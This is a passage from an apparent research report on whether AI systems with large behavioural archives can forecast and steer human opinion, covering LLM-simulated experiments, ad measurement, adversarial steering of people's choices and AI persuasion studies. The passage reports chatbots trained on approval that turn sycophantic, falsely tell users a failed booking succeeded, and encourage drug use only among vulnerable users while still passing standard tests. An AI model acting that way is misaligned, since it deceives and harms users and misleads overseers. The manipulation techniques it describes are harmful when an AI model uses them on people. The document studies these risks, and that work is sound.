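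By one standard measure, the models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. This was partly because the simulated participants were too similar to one another, which inflates standardised effects. GPT-4 also made the differences between group averages 147 per cent larger. Cui and colleagues point out that models do not get tired or distracted as human participants do.

The models also found significant effects in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where the original studies had found none. Some of these effects may be real but too small for the human studies to detect. But the figures for GPT-4 imply that it produced a significant effect in about 85 per cent of cases where people had shown one and in 68 per cent where they had not. Since 73 per cent of the original effects were significant, a significant result from GPT-4 would raise the chance that people had shown the effect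 too only from 73 to 78 per cent.

GPT-4 reproduced 42 per cent of the effects in studies that involved race and 77 per cent in the others. Claude showed no clear gap. Cui and colleagues suspect that models trained to give socially acceptable answers tend not to simulate people who would give unacceptable ones. If so, the weakness comes from post-training, and a developer who wanted accurate forecasts of prejudice could probably fix it.

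Newer models can also underreact. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments that told people how widely their compatriots shared their concern about climate change. This information shifted real participants' beliefs about other people's views by 0.351 SD, but shifted simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065 SD. Claude's errors in predicting the effects on people's intentions to speak up or act were small, but so were the effects on real participants' intentions.

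### Economics trials in 2026

Survey experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading something. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models on a broader set of studies, mostly randomised trials of economic interventions. The models, without internet access, read the plans that researchers had registered before their trials and gave a numerical forecast for each outcome, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Every study first reported its results in 2026, after the training data of the models tested on it ended.

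On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. Its average squared error was 47 per cent lower than if it had always forecast zero, and 39 per cent lower than if it had forecast the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. GPT-6 Astra also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. When its forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the real effect tended to be about 0.086 SD higher. The equivalent figure for GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments would be roughly 0.05 SD.

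The models were newer, and Vivalt asked them for the effect directly instead of having them play the participants. Because both changed at once, it is hard to say which reduced the exaggeration.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range would help a persuader decide whether to test a message on real people or send it without testing.

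Vivalt's sample may make the models look more accurate than they are. Only 1,459 of 14,103 candidate questions passed the screening, and most of the rest failed because they did not correspond to a clear result in the paper. Researchers also tend to reveal what they expect in their registered plans, and some include results from a pilot study. Vivalt removed the papers with pilot findings and got similar results, but a model that repeats a researcher's well-informed guess will still appear to predict well. Models also forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately, and someone designing a new campaign might have only a sentence or two to give the model.

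Researchers had earlier tested GPT-4 on 319 published field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings such as schools and shops. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries. Some of those results could have been in GPT-4's training data, so Vivalt's smaller set of new studies is better evidence.

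### Faults in the literature

A model that learns from research papers also learns their mistakes. The best understood comes from journals' preference for significant results.

Suppose a letter to people with overdue taxes truly raises the share who pay within a month by 2 pp, and 100 teams each run a small trial of it. Chance makes their estimates differ, with a standard error of 2 points, so about two-thirds of the teams get an answer between 0 and 4. If journals accept only significant positive results, a team needs an estimate above $1.96 \times 2 = 3.92$ to publish. That threshold is 0.96 standard errors above the truth, and the average published estimate is

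$$2 + 2 \times \frac{\phi(0.96)}{1 - \Phi(0.96)} \approx 5.0.$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at that point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below it. About 17 of the 100 teams publish. Someone who read all their papers would conclude that the letter works two and a half times as well as it does, even though every team reported honestly. If each trial had sixteen times as many people, the standard error would be 0.5, about 98 teams would publish, and their average would be almost exactly 2.

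The real literature shows signs of the same selection. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They got a significant result in the same direction for 49 per cent of the papers and 55 per cent of the claims. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For about a tenth of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

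Tyner and colleagues also estimated that 90 per cent of the claims in a sample of papers were statistically significant. Researchers are very unlikely to be right that often, so many of their failures must have gone unreported. A replication can also fail for innocent reasons, such as changing times or different kinds of participants, and effects normally shrink somewhat when researchers replicate only positive results. But a persuader who relied on the published figures would often get weaker results than expected.

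These results make the replication rates in Cui and colleagues' study less reassuring. Their models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects, while Tyner's human participants reproduced 55 per cent of published claims. The comparison is rough because the two projects tested different studies. Still, a model that confirms published findings more often than people do may have learned more about what journals publish than about how people behave. Chiron could have the same problem, since Ye and colleagues trained it to match published effects and tested it on other published effects.

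However, publication bias cannot fully explain the exaggeration. The human effects in Cui and colleagues' comparison came from published papers and were probably already inflated, yet the models' effects were two to three times larger.

The literature is also limited because social scientists have long recruited most of their participants in a few rich countries. All 70 of Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments used Americans, and Bickley notes that even within the United States, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. These results are weak evidence of how well a model could forecast reactions in Nigeria or Vietnam.

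Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested language models on data from an experiment that tried 11 ways of encouraging concern or action about the climate on 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regression models trained on real answers. But their forecasts of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regression models. The language models did not forecast effects noticeably better in the countries where they predicted individuals well.

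These models are small and old, and GPT-6 Astra would presumably do better, but the lesson about choosing between methods should last longer. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar people's answers, predictions of individuals improved, but errors in predicted treatment effects grew in eight out of nine comparisons. A developer who worked only on making simulated people resemble real ones could therefore make the simulation worse at predicting what changes people.

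The errors were largest for behaviour. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11, because many people who worry about the climate do nothing. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39. Li and Ji conclude that the models seem to infer people's behaviour partly from their beliefs. The research literature may encourage this mistake, since questionnaires are cheaper to run than studies that observe behaviour. The experiments that Cui and colleagues used left out observed behaviour, group discussion and anything that unfolded over months, all of which matter in politics.

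### Experts and megastudies

*Megastudies* test many interventions at once on one population and measure the same outcome for each. A gym chain might, for example, randomly assign its members to fifty reminder schemes and count their visits. Separate experiments differ in their participants, timing and measures, so a reader cannot easily tell which intervention is best. A megastudy lets researchers rank the interventions fairly, and they can ask experts to predict the ranking beforehand.

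Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the real results than they had in the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts. Choosing between treatments within a megastudy is probably closer to what a campaign does than predicting results across separate experiments. A high correlation across 70 experiments may partly reflect an ability to predict which subjects people change their minds about more easily, which does not help anyone choose between fifty letters about the same tax.

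If the effects of fifty messages follow a bell curve, the best is on average 2.25 standard deviations better than the average message. A forecaster whose predictions correlate with the true effects at $r$ can expect to gain $2.25r$ standard deviations over a random choice by picking the predicted winner. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a correlation of 0.4 would gain 0.9 points and a correlation of 0.8 would gain 1.8. These gains are small for one person but could decide a close election if they lasted until polling day. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model's ranking is coarser than it looks, so the predicted winner and the runner-up may be impossible to tell apart.

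Human experts forecast well as a group but not especially well individually. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts covering 100 social science projects, 66 of which had reported results. The average forecast was quite predictive, although people overestimated effects, as GPT-4 did. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

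*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and expert forecasts of one large study of emotions and gender. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. More recently, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 29 per cent lower than GPT-5.1's on the same questions in Vivalt's sample. Current models may well beat pooled experts, although Vivalt did not compare them with human forecasters on these trials.

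If specialists who have read the relevant papers forecast no better than other academics, perhaps most of the skill comes from ordinary knowledge of people rather than from the research literature, and a model could get that knowledge from novels and forums. None of these studies trained a model without the social science literature to see how much worse it would do.

The nearest evidence comes from training an existing model further on research data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual responses from past experiments. Their data covered 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and they report that in completely new studies their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the spread of real answers.

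In a parallel case from neuroscience, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared general models, a specialised model and human experts in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. The general models were right 81 per cent of the time, the experts 63 per cent and the specialised model 86 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Research data and specialised training therefore seem to help, but the general models were already well ahead of the experts.

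Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and models currently make somewhat different mistakes. A campaign could combine the two cheaply and then test the most promising messages on real people.

The same method works for harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. According to Bickley, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts could still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing collection.

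## Predicting behaviour and changing it

To forecast an experiment, a model has to predict what an intervention will do. Most of the archive is observational data, so a model trained on it could predict people's behaviour very well and still be wrong about how to change it. For example, people who buy a pram usually buy nappies later, but a shop that gave prams to random passers-by would sell few extra nappies.

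### Observing and intervening

Statisticians write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ among the cases in which $x$ happened. If $x$ is buying a pram and $y$ is buying nappies within a year, this probability is high. They write $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ if someone steps in and makes $x$ happen, whatever would have happened otherwise. If a shop gives prams to random passers-by, the probability that a recipient buys nappies is only slightly above the share of all passers-by who do. The first probability is enough to forecast what people will do, but anyone trying to change what they do needs the second.

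Suppose a company has 100,000 potential customers. Half are keen and have a 10 per cent chance of buying without seeing an advert, while the other half have a 2 per cent chance. An advert reaches 80 per cent of the keen half and 20 per cent of the others, and it raises the chance of buying by 1 percentage point for everyone who sees it.

| | Reached | Buyers among them | Not reached | Buyers among them |
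|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen half | 40,000 | 4,400 (11%) | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Other half | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 40,000 | 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 4,700 (9.4%) | 50,000 | 1,800 (3.6%) |

The naive estimate of the advert's effect is the difference between the people it reached and the rest:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{advert}) - P(\text{buy} \mid \text{no advert}) = 9.4 - 3.6 = 5.8 \text{ pp}.$$

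If the company showed the advert to everyone, 7 per cent would buy, and if it showed the advert to no one, 6 per cent would. The true effect is therefore

$$P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{advert})) - P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{no advert})) = 7 - 6 = 1 \text{ pp}.$$

The other 4.8 points come from the advert tending to reach people who were already more likely to buy. The 9.4 per cent is still a good prediction, and a warehouse manager should use it to decide how much stock to order. But an executive who paid to reach the remaining 50,000 people, expecting 2,900 more sales, would get only 500.

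The company can get the right answer from its records if they show which half each person belongs to. Among keen people the advert's effect is 11 minus 10, and among the others it is 3 minus 2, so it is 1 pp in both. In general,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

where $z$ stands for everything that affects both who gets the advert and who buys. This formula gives a defender of the archive argument some hope, because the more an archive records about people, the more likely it is to contain $z$.

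### Facebook's adverts

Facebook has unusually detailed records and many randomised experiments, so researchers can check whether the records alone would have given the right answers. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer did this in *Close Enough?* (2022) with 663 advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The median experiment included about 7.4 million people.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Facebook sells advertising space by auction, and it entered the advertiser's bids for both groups. When the advert won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up advert instead, which is what that person would have seen without the campaign. Comparing the groups gives the advert's true effect.

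The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover the same effect from the test group, by comparing people who had seen the advert with people who hadn't. The two sets of people differ for much the same reason as in the worked example. Facebook's auction favours users who seem likely to do what the advertiser wants, and people who use Facebook often also tend to do more online, including shopping.

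The researchers tried to correct for these differences using more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, number of friends, interests, recent clicks on adverts, earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond. They used two methods. *Matching* compares people who were about equally likely to see the advert. *Double machine learning* also predicts how likely each person was to buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison.

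The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advert raised an outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the typical effect on late steps nearly fivefold. When the experiment found a clear effect, the method's estimate differed significantly from the experimental result three-quarters of the time. It did no better when the experiment found no clear effect. A smaller study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), compared older methods with 15 Facebook experiments. In half of the experiments, the estimated effect on purchases was off by a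 factor of three.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook knew a great deal about its users but did not keep the details of each auction, such as which other adverts were competing at that moment. Recording billions of auctions a day would be very expensive, and an experiment is cheaper.

This is evidence against the idea that a big enough archive would make experiments unnecessary, because much of the missing information was about how Facebook chose whom to show the advert to, which people's messages would not reveal. Messages might still have helped somewhat, since the 5,000 facts did not include the text of any. Someone who has just told a friend "my washing machine died" is about to shop for one whatever adverts appear.

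Better predictions can also lead a persuader to target the wrong people. Suppose an advert changes the minds of undecided people only. A model that accurately ranks everyone by their chance of buying will put the keenest customers at the top, and an advertiser who starts there will spend the budget on people who needed no persuading.

### An AI that may only read

A hypothetical AI holds every message anyone has ever sent, with dates and recipients, but it can't send a message, run an experiment or ask anyone else to run one.

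This AI could forecast which couples will separate and which employees will resign, as long as nobody interferes. It would know what each community finds funny or insulting. It would also have read millions of people's explanations of why they changed their minds, although those explanations are often wrong.

An AI could learn something about cause and effect from natural experiments, situations in which chance determined who got what. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) gives examples from marketing. Companies plan their Super Bowl adverts months ahead, but more people in a city watch the game when the local team is in it, so the team's success changes how many people see the adverts without changing the adverts. When two companies' bids for a place in search results are nearly tied, one of them gets the better place almost by chance. A casino had sent out promotions by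 a known rule based on how customers gambled, so researchers knew exactly which differences between customers to correct for.

Accidents happen with messages too. A network fails for an afternoon, and everyone in one town gets the news late. A message meant for one Anna goes to another. People send an estimated 100 billion instant messages a day, so if one in ten million went astray like this, there would be 10,000 such accidents daily.

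The archive would also contain other people's experiments. Companies routinely run *A/B tests*, in which they show each customer one of two versions of something, chosen at random, and compare the results. A shop might email half its mailing list "Sale ends tonight" and the other half "A gift for you". The archive would hold both versions, along with the order confirmations that followed. If the two groups looked alike in all their earlier messages, the AI could reasonably infer that the shop had split them at random. Unlike the research literature, the archive would include the tests that failed, because a shop's emails stay in its customers' inboxes whether or not they sold anything.

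Patterns in observational data can sometimes also show the direction of causation. *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, a 2023 post by the forum author trevor, quotes an explanation by the writer Zack M. Davis. In the example, trust in doctors and fear of needles are unrelated in the population, but each is related to getting vaccinated. Among vaccinated people, those who fear needles trust doctors more than the rest do. This would make sense if trust and fear both affect vaccination, since someone who hates needles needs more trust to get vaccinated. It would be hard to explain if vaccination caused the trust and the fear.

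Even if people who trust doctors are more likely to get vaccinated, trust may not be the cause. Growing up with a nurse for a mother, for example, might make people both trust doctors and get vaccinated. If trust itself had no effect, a campaign to raise it would not increase vaccination. Having every message would help the AI find such hidden causes, but it could never be sure that it had found them all.

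Without tests, the AI also couldn't learn much about how people respond to messages that nobody has sent, or to a kind of sender that hasn't existed before. Natural experiments cover only what happened by chance, so the archive might contain ten thousand misdirected birthday greetings but no misdirected argument about pensions. The AI's knowledge would also go out of date as soon as someone used it widely, because people respond differently to a trick once they notice it.

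It is hard to see how such an AI could be dangerous while it obeyed the rule. An AI that never sends anything can't persuade anyone, and once it starts sending messages and reading the replies, it is testing. The thought experiment is therefore more useful for judging where an AI would start than how far it could get. An AI with the archive would begin with better guesses, but one with no archive and a million users could soon find out which of its guesses worked.

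### Platforms that watch and act

Social media companies can already run tests on a large scale. Many use *bandit algorithms*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. These shift people towards the better version as results come in, whereas in an ordinary A/B test half of the audience sees the worse version until the test ends. In one common design, the software keeps a range of plausible click rates for each version, draws a number at random from each range and shows the next visitor the version with the highest number. Versions with little data have wide ranges, so the software still tries them now and then.

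The random draws let the company learn $P(\text{click} \mid do(\text{show}))$, which is what a persuader needs, without any theory of why a version works. A *contextual* bandit also uses the company's stored records on each visitor, so it can learn to show one headline to commuters and another to students.

In March 2018 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, warned on Twitter that Facebook can both measure everything about its users and control what they read (thread text posted to a mailing list by Morlock Elloi, 2018). He wrote that "access to both perception and action" makes influencing people an AI problem, because software can observe users, adjust what they see and repeat until they hold the desired opinions. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) quotes his conclusion that a company which chooses people's news for many years effectively controls their worldview.

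Chollet described specific methods in the essay *What worries me about AI*, which Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes at length. A platform could show approval, perhaps from bots, when a user expresses a favoured view, and disapproval when the user expresses a disfavoured one. It could find an article that had changed the minds of people with similar psychological profiles and show it to the user. Eventually it might write such articles itself, each for a single reader. Chollet thought the technology of 2018 "may well suffice" for controlling a population's politics.

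Mind Matters replies that supermarkets manipulate shoppers too, with lighting, floor plans and confusing layouts, and that nobody panics about them because people are "only as manipulated as we choose to be". People can leave a platform, and many do, but supermarkets are an odd example, because shops would have no reason to pay for the layout if shoppers could simply decide not to respond to it. The comparison is better evidence that constant testing can produce real but limited influence, which people put up with partly because they don't notice it.

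A more serious problem for Chollet's argument is that the loop works only if its result can be measured. Facebook can tell within seconds whether a user clicked, but not how the user voted, and it could learn what the user thinks about immigration only by asking or by guessing from posts. Simon DeDeo, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nautilus that Facebook's product is designed to make money. A system that searches for whatever keeps people scrolling may well change their opinions, but the company isn't choosing which opinions they end up with.

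Small effects also need enormous tests. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in an outcome that happens at rate $p$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people. To detect a rise in clicks from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 8,000 people per group. In Gordon and colleagues' Facebook experiments, the median effect on late steps such as buying was only 0.02 pp, or two extra people in 10,000. Together with the median lift of 5 per cent, that suggests that about 0.4 per cent would have acted anyway, and detecting such an effect would take about 1.6 million people per group. Only a very large platform can run many tests of that size, so Chollet was right to worry about platforms more than about other holders of data.

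It is well documented that Facebook can observe people, randomly vary what they see and measure what they do next. Its advertising experiments depend on this, and researchers have also run experiments on whole news feeds. Chollet extrapolates from clicks and purchases to beliefs when he claims that the same methods could control a population's politics.

### Trevor's claims about states

trevor goes further than Chollet and argues that platforms and intelligence agencies have probably already automated manipulation. The most convincing part of the argument is that nobody needs to intend it. The post discusses a tweet that says people's feeds reflect what they pay attention to, so that anyone with an unpleasant feed should click on nicer things. According to trevor, this leads readers to think they were in control all along and that critics of social media just use it badly. An algorithm from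 the late 2000s could have found that people who saw such a tweet came back more often, and it would then have shown the tweet more widely, although neither its author nor the company had planned to manipulate anyone.

It is not known whether that happened with this tweet, but the mechanism is common. Software that maximises one number will use any method that raises it, including methods its designers would have rejected.

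The claims about covert state use have much less support. trevor suggests that agencies could record how fast people scroll past each post, where their eyes rest and how their faces move, and use these data to map how people form beliefs. In an example trevor labels hypothetical, Western agencies alter the feeds of anti-war bloggers until the bloggers' facial expressions resemble those of people with severe depression. The post offers no documents or witnesses to show that any agency has done this. Instead, it argues that states would want such methods and that large technology companies have the data.

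In the post, trevor gives a 95 per cent chance that companies or agencies from the United States, Russia or China used similar methods to steer opinion about the war in Ukraine or COVID-19. trevor adds that the theory would be wrong if it turned out they had only used the kind of censorship described in the Twitter Files, a set of leaked company documents.

That test is fair in principle but would be hard to carry out. trevor expects these methods to have a low rate of detection, so finding no sign of them would be only weak evidence against their use. In the comments, a reader asks why the American government had not done more against TikTok if it understood how well a platform could steer people. The United States did pass a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, and the law's supporters cited manipulation as well as data collection. This shows that politicians feared such methods, but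 not that anyone had made them work.

### Practising on simulated people

Testing on real people is slow, and someone may notice. An AI could instead practise on a behaviour model and approach real people only once it had a method that worked on the model. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that this is possible in simple games.

In one game, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees a smiling face for a win or a sad face for a loss. Before each choice, software decides which squares would win. The researchers wanted the software to make players prefer a square they had picked in advance. The software could not assign more wins to that square, because it had to assign exactly 25 to each.

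They first trained a small neural network, the *learner model*, to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, by having it play against the learner model many thousands of times and rewarding it whenever the model chose the target square. Finally, they let the adversary assign the wins for 157 real people.

Those people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of wins available. In simulations, the adversary gave the target square a run of early wins. The adversary assigned the other square's wins to moments when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them.

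The adversary did better against the learner model, which chose the target 76 per cent of the time, than against people. Some drop in performance is expected, because the learner model only approximates people and was trained on data from a different group. The drop could be larger with a worse model. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, when it played by itself, was slow to change its choice after the odds had swapped. An adversary that practised on Centaur might learn to rely on this slowness, which people don't share.

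Behavioural records clearly helped the adversary steer choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of real players. When they tested it on the model of real players, it got the target choice only 58 per cent of the time, so using the records of 484 strangers raised the success rate by about 18 points in simulation. The adversary trained using those records had no earlier data on the people it later steered, though it followed each person's choices during the game.

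In another game, players had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. This adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. It received no information about how the player was doing, so it could rely only on knowledge of people in general. The effect was modest, with players making 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order.

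The third game is closer to ordinary manipulation. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could give some to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The method can also serve kind purposes. Another adversary, trained to make the earnings equal, brought them closer together.

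The stakes were a few dollars at most, and the adversary controlled everything that mattered in the game. No persuader has that much control over a voter. This success may also not carry over to the archive because the training data came from games in which the experimenters or their software decided what each player saw. In the trust game, for instance, the partner's repayments were random. The learner model was therefore trained on interventions and their results. A learner model trained on ordinary messages would pick up the same false effects as the observational estimates of Facebook's adverts, and an adversary would be trained on those effects.

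Dezfouli and colleagues also mention the risk that an adversary pushes the learner model into situations that were rare in its training data, where its predictions are poor. They suggest testing on people, retraining the learner model on the results and repeating. That would probably work, but it requires further experiments on people.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies already train their models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about one in a thousand of its chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million stored messages to predict which would get a heart. To check the reward model, they used it to score ten versions of the chatbot. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of Meta's tests of those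 versions on real users.

Stored records worked much better here than they did with Facebook's adverts, probably because chat logs contain most of what determined each message. Facebook chose who would see an advert using information it later discarded. A chatbot writes its reply from the conversation, and the reward model could read up to ten turns of it. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so two similar users will often get different replies. This makes chat logs closer to a randomised experiment than most observational data are.

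Han and colleagues then trained chatbots using the reward model and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test on randomly assigned users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

It also started saying goodbye too often. In the stored conversations, people tended to give a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The trained chatbot used the word about four times as often as the baseline, and sometimes repeated it in reply after reply to users who were still talking. It had learned that $P(\text{heart} \mid \text{bye})$ was high and acted as if $P(\text{heart} \mid do(\text{bye}))$ were high too. Training on the logs could not correct this mistake, because they presumably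 contained very few goodbyes mid-conversation.

Seeking users' approval can do more harm than that. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after its release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company believes that several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. *Position* (2026) argues that such failures are predictable, because a model rewarded for affirming people will come to agree with them when it should only be supporting them.

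In simulations, the same kind of training has produced outright manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When its ticket-booking tool failed, one chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

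The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions in their background information, and gave the other 98 per cent sensible advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the tests contained few of the cues it responded to.

Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking chatbot's training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but didn't make it much less harmful.

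Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users and wrote the instructions that determined which ones would reward bad advice. Their results show that training on approval can find users' weaknesses where they exist, but not how common those weaknesses are among real people. Meta's experiment involved real users, and its visible results were exclamation marks and unwanted goodbyes. Meta also rewarded safety and helpfulness and limited how far the chatbot could move from its starting point, so a less careful company might get worse results.

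Approval is also only an indirect measure of influence, since people can love a message that doesn't change what they think or do. Someone who wanted to persuade people could instead train the reward model on measured changes of opinion, as some researchers have done. Either kind of training could use personal records. The therapy chatbot recognised its vulnerable users from a short description of their character, and assistants that keep notes on their users, such as ChatGPT and Muse, may have a similar description before a conversation starts.

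## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion easier

A charity that telephones people for donations could keep a file on each person it calls, with their age, job and past gifts. It could also log what each caller said and how much money came in, which would help show which messages worked. People who worry about the archive mostly have data like the files in mind, since private messages reveal a lot about their writers but seldom record a stranger's attempts to persuade them.

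The effect of message $m$ on person $i$ has two parts,

$$\tau_i(m) = a_m + b_{im},$$

where $a_m$ is the message's average effect on everyone and $b_{im}$ is how much better or worse it works on this person. The log helps the charity find messages with a high average effect. The files help it match messages to people, which pays only if $b_{im}$ varies a lot. If nearly everyone responds best to the same appeal, the charity gains little from knowing who has picked up the phone.

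### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of both kinds of data. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

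The researchers gave the models data about participants in three ways. The simplest was to include the participant's first rating and written explanation of it in the prompt. The second was to train models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. The third was to give the same information to a reward model that chose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any study.

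Data about which messages worked helped more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.32 percentage points. It helped leading models less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

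| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the listener | 8.5 pp | 0.43 pp |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.32 pp |
| Reward model, leading models | 9.8 pp | 0.63 pp |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.34 pp | 2.26 pp |
| Ten times the computing in pretraining (projected) | 10.6 pp | 1.59 pp |

The prompt in the table, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two other prompts did worse than the plain instruction. One asked for moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and the other for deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Both methods depend on understanding the listener, so either the models did this badly or it matters less than campaigners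 think.

The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint. That is at least as high as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Someone with a good log of past conversations may therefore not need a leading model or personal information about the people they want to persuade.

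Some of the change lasted. When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

The 0.43 pp is the gain from adding a file to a conversation, in which the model already learns something about the listener. GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp with a 200-word message and by 2.94 pp more when it talked to them. Part of that difference may come from answering each person's own objections, a form of personalisation that needs no records. A conversation also contains more argument than a short message, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

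### Why persuasion cost accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. A language model with web search checked 466,769 of these claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate.

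When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. It therefore made about twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes will probably run out of solid ones and use weaker ones, and most listeners cannot tell which are which during the conversation.

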